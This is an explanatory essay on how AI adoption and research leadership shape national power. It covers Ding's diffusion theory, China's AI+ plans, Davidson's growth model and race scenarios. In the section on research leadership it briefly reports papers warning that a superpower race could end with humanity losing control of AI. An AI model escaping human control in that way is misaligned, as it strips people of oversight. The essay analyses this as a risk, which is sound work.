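Slow adoption weakens the deployment loop, but it can protect the first deployers to adopt AI successfully. In the mortgage example, the first bank to reorganize might earn an extra $400 per mortgage for years if its competitors struggle with their records and rules. A developer entering banking would face some of the same obstacles. It could avoid reorganizing an old business by starting a new one, but it would still need data, regulatory permission and staff who understand lending.

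### Why profit doesn't make most deployers powerful

If 1,000 companies each earned an extra $100 million a year by using AI, together they would gain $100 billion, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026. But if the companies were about equally successful, none could use its share to dictate to the others. A customer who disliked one bank's terms could go to another, and an AI developer that lost one of the companies as a customer would still have the other 999.

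A deployer becomes powerful when others depend on it and have no alternative. AI could put a bank in that position if better service or lower costs drove other banks out of the market, but competition and antitrust law work against this. Distributors are much closer to that position from the start. Apple can decide whether a developer's assistant gets a place in Siri, and a small developer may have no other good way to reach iPhone users. Apple's power is still narrower than a government's, because Apple can hurt a developer's sales but can't stop it from doing research or selling its model elsewhere.

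A defense ministry's power does not depend on profit. AI could make its weapons and intelligence more effective, and the ministry can choose among developers as long as several have suitable models. If only one developer had one, the ministry would depend on that company's willingness to keep supplying it and on the model doing what the ministry wanted.

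## What countries gain from leading in research and from wide adoption

A government that doesn't want its army or economy to depend on a foreign AI developer can try to get the best models built at home. It can also accept models that are slightly behind and concentrate on getting them widely used in factories, offices and hospitals. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks history shows that countries gain more from wide use than from early invention.

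### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Many scholars have attributed the rise of great powers to their dominance of a "leading sector", a fast-growing new industry such as textiles or chemicals. Jeffrey Ding rejects this explanation in a 2024 book, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy faster than its rivals, even if a rival invented it.

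Using a technology across many industries can add more to output than a large gain in one industry. In a hypothetical economy where chemicals make up 3% of output, doubling the chemical industry's productivity adds about 3% to the total. A technology that raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 70% of the economy, adds 7%.

Ding thinks a country mainly needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, and that a few brilliant inventors aren't enough. British mechanics' institutes taught such skills in evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and American universities taught them through computer science degrees in the computer age.

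### Germany's chemists and America's engineers

Ding's best-known case is the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States became the most productive economy, although a theory based on leading sectors would predict that Germany would, because it had the leading chemists and dominated the chemical industry.

American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. A machine that cut identical parts for guns could, with some changes, cut them for sewing machines. The United States was also better at applying chemistry. Ding told The GW Hatchet that German universities dominated chemical research but failed to create the combination of skills that became chemical engineering. American chemical engineers used the same basic processes in many industries.

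Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* quotes Ding's estimate that more than five decades passed before key innovations in electricity transformed manufacturing. Factories had to change their layouts, and workers had to learn new skills.

The case is good evidence about productivity but weaker evidence about power. Germany's chemical industry didn't make it the richest country, but the industry's method of making ammonia using nitrogen from the air let the country keep producing explosives in the First World War after a blockade cut off imported nitrates. A leading sector can therefore matter a great deal in a war even if it adds little to total output.

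Ding's measure of power combines the size of an economy with its efficiency. He puts China's GDP at about 65% of America's. China has four times the population, so its GDP per person is about 16% of America's. Simply multiplying the two percentages would give China about a tenth of American power, an estimate few generals would accept.

The theory is also hard to use for identifying good institutions in advance. Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, complain that Ding judges which training systems work by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding blames Japan's failure to overtake the United States on the slow spread of computers through its economy. Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan failed because it had far fewer people and, even more, because its politics and culture held back economic reform. Such explanations are hard to separate because there have been so few industrial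 revolutions to study.

### What changes when the technology does research

Wei and Solingen raise the most important doubt about applying the theory to AI. They ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly that its self-replication drives its spread.

Adopting electricity required people to train electricians and redesign factories, so a country with more engineers had a lasting advantage. If AI agents can do an engineer's job, a country with few engineers could rent a million of them. Its supply of human engineers, which Ding considers decisive, would then matter much less.

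Automated AI research could remove another condition that Ding's cases depended on. American engineers could use German chemistry because its discoveries became known abroad, and they had decades to apply them. If AI keeps producing better AI in secret, a country that excels at adoption may always be adopting an outdated version.

But companies with artificial engineers still have to reorganize work, share data and decide who is liable for mistakes. These tasks slow adoption even among firms that can already buy the best models. Artificial engineers are therefore a stronger objection to Ding's emphasis on skills than to his claim that a country gains little from an invention it doesn't use.

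Ding expects the United States to gain an advantage from AI because it has a broader base of software engineers and more companies that use information technology well. He criticizes American policymakers for concentrating on keeping inventions from China, and especially for turning away Chinese students who would add to that base of engineers.

### China's deployment policy

China's government has made wide use of AI a national goal. In an April 2026 working paper, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen call its approach "diffusion-forward." They think American companies mainly use AI to speed up office work, while China wants to build it into factories, robots and logistics, where the country is already strong.

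The Chinese state pursues this goal as both an investor and a regulator. More than 2,000 government funds invest in industries such as semiconductors and robotics, and local officials turn national targets into local projects. The main national plan is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) adds targets for factories and encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and AI models.

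| Goal | Target for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Use of smart devices and AI agents | Over 70% (over 90% by 2030) |
| General-purpose large models applied in depth in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI agents for industry | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical applications for other companies to copy | 500 |
| Companies chosen as examples | 1,000 |

The plan doesn't explain how to measure its 70% target. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats such targets mainly as a signal. He says officials respond by starting projects that may help their careers, and investors follow. Many of the projects are wasteful, but he thinks similar campaigns for the internet in 2015 and AI in 2017 sped up both industries.

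UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, shows how the policy can work. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company and helped it join the local car industry's supply chain. The Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. Production grew fast, but a thousand robots make little difference in a country with roughly 100 million manufacturing workers. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that robot hands still lack human dexterity and models trained on text are poorly suited to a busy factory floor.

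Counts of AI services are also weak evidence of adoption, because a registered service may have few users. By early 2026, China's internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them linked to the state. In the United States, 31.3% of working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, according to Microsoft figures in Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*. That put the country 21st out of 147, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%. Microsoft's figure counts people, while China's target covers devices and agents, so the two are a poor basis for judging which country is ahead. The Emirates' high rate also shows that wide use alone doesn't make a country a great power.

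China may struggle to pay for its plan. Sheehan wrote in 2025 that government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%, and that private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. State money has filled part of the gap. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, state investors have led some of the industry's largest funding rounds.

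Successful adoption could also cause problems. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer warns that fast adoption could eliminate jobs for graduates before the government can respond. Chen adds that China's factories could end up with too much capacity, falling prices and trade conflicts, as happened with solar panels and electric cars.

### China's work at the frontier

China emphasizes deployment but is still pursuing the best models. The State Council's plan also calls for basic research on AI models, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. The manufacturing plan includes advanced training chips and laboratories for new kinds of AI.

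Johnson (2025) sees AI deployment and frontier research in China as supporting each other. Deployment brings in money and political support, while frontier research makes China less dependent on other countries and could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work. In April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. By July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese AI was competing at the global frontier.

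Sheehan finds less evidence that China is racing to AGI. The AI+ plan contains relatively little about frontier models. Because China has limited money, chips and talent, he takes the plan's focus on applications as a sign of the Party's real priority, though he can't rule out a large secret program.

Chen rejects the choice between research leadership and wide adoption. He calls diffusion the end game but considers frontier breakthroughs perhaps the most important factor driving it. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) report that some of UBTECH's factory robots run on a model based on DeepSeek R1. A better model could make every robot more useful, but a country would still need factories to build the robots and customers to buy them.

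### How one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes the opposing case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Like Erdil and Barnett, he expects growth to speed up once an economy can spend its output on more AI workers and machines. He illustrates this with the formula:

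Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a larger economy grows faster.

Suppose a country's annual growth rate equals its output multiplied by 0.002, and two countries start with outputs of 25 and 10. The larger one grows at 5% a year at first and the smaller one at 2%. After 15 years their outputs are 100 and about 14, so the larger country's lead has grown from 2.5 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The formula gives the larger country infinite output after 20 years, so it can describe only the period before physical limits matter.

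The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would act like a single economy three times the size of the US economy and would grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

He thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Because a 25% share can't grow eightfold, the rise has to be in the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. An increase from 1:3 to 8:3 would bring the US share to 73%.

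A group of countries could pass the threshold sooner, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that no Western country has enough demand on its own to match China's scale, so the West can keep its edge only by pooling its demand and production.

### How long it takes to get from 25% to 50%

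At 25% of world output, a country produces a third as much as everyone else combined. To reach 50%, it has to triple its output relative to theirs. If it grows at a constant rate g and the others grow at h, the number of years is:

t = ln 3 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

The table assumes that the rest of the world grows by 3% a year.

| Leader's growth | Difference | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% |
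|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 point | 114 | 341 |
| 5% | 2 points | 57 | 171 |
| 8% | 5 points | 23 | 70 |
| 13% | 10 points | 12 | 36 |
| 23% | 20 points | 6 | 19 |
| 33% | 30 points | 4 | 13 |

Furman expects AI to add about one percentage point to American productivity growth. At that rate, the United States would need more than a century to reach half of world output, even if the rest of the world gained nothing from AI. According to Kang, China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year between 1990 and 2019. If the United States grew that fast, it would reach half of world output in 18 years. But China could copy technology that richer countries already had, while a leader has to invent its own.

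A short lead in AI wouldn't give a country most of the world's output unless growth became extraordinarily fast. If the leader grew at 33% a year for six months before everyone else caught up, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 27.5%. With a two-year lead, it would reach about 36%. A six-month lead would take it past 50% if its output doubled every three months. Davidson thinks economies could eventually double in weeks, but he has estimated that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and factories would take about a year to double.

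### Why a leader might be unable to keep its technology at home

Davidson's own main doubt is that other countries could copy the leader. They can study its products, hire experts, steal designs or train their models on the output of the leader's models. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many of its companies' profitable sales abroad.

The location of factories makes such a policy even harder. Most of the world's machines, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by working with them. For example, it might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American developers competed to sell this advice, German companies might keep most of the profit.

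Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He considers the most likely form to be an American-led bloc that denies AI chips to authoritarian countries. A group that had seized power in the United States might also try, since it could overrule companies and voters who wanted to trade.

An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. That would protect new algorithms better than new machines, because a buyer can take a robot apart to see how it works, even if AI designed it.

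If copying is hard to prevent, industrial countries have some protection even without leading models. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and chips, which powerful AI will need. China's factories would also be valuable for this reason, so its deployment policy could benefit it even if the United States automated AI research first.

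Copying also matters less if a temporary leader can take lasting control of a resource. Davidson's example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that controlled most of the rest could stay ahead even after others copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of that energy.

### The view that research leadership decides everything

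*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) goes further than Davidson. In its fast-progress scenario, access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines what happens between countries, including which is strongest militarily. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its advantage "can only grow".

The paper predicts a race between superpowers with three possible results: one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, humanity loses control of AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks before it is too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a decisive lead could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy, and that the race toward it could end in a loss of control.

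The paper describes the race as almost hopeless for smaller countries. They could ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, but they would have no protection if the winner later turned on them.

The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is a strong assumption. In RAND's two-bloc model, it corresponds to a research loop that is stronger than copying and everything else that helps a follower. The advantage could shrink if new ideas became much harder to find or the follower stole the leader's models. A visible lead could also make a country less safe before it made the country dominant, because a rival might attack. According to the paper itself, if AI progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, outcomes would probably depend on many factors and be harder to predict.

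### Whether China is catching up

If strategic advantage depends entirely on research leadership, followers should fall further behind once AI does most AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that middle-ranking AI countries might then never catch up. oiip's *The Great AI Game* emphasizes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models repeatedly catch up with the most advanced models within months. In Ding's theory, such gaps matter much less than how widely each country uses the AI it has.

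The record through 2026 better supports the view that followers stay close to the leader than the view that the leader pulls away. Schneider and Mittelsteadt predicted in 2023 that the gap between American and Chinese algorithms would narrow, and the best Chinese open models now trail American ones by months. Research at Anthropic appears to have sped up over the same period without leaving the Chinese models far behind.

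When both sides speed up, the gap in capability can grow even if the delay between them stays the same. American laboratories also keep some of their strongest models private, so public tests can't measure any lead those models give them.

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. *AI 2027* estimates that China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Chen thinks American export controls have slowed the leading Chinese laboratories but also pushed China to build its own chips. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from less than 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later. That increase overstates the suppliers' technical progress, because the controls also kept foreign competitors out.

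There is no sign yet that the United States is outgrowing the world. Its lead in frontier AI has brought only small productivity gains, far below the growth differences that would matter within a decade according to the table. This isn't strong evidence against Davidson, whose argument concerns a time after AI can do all work, including physical labor. It also doesn't count against Ding, who expects no significant productivity gains from AI before 2030.
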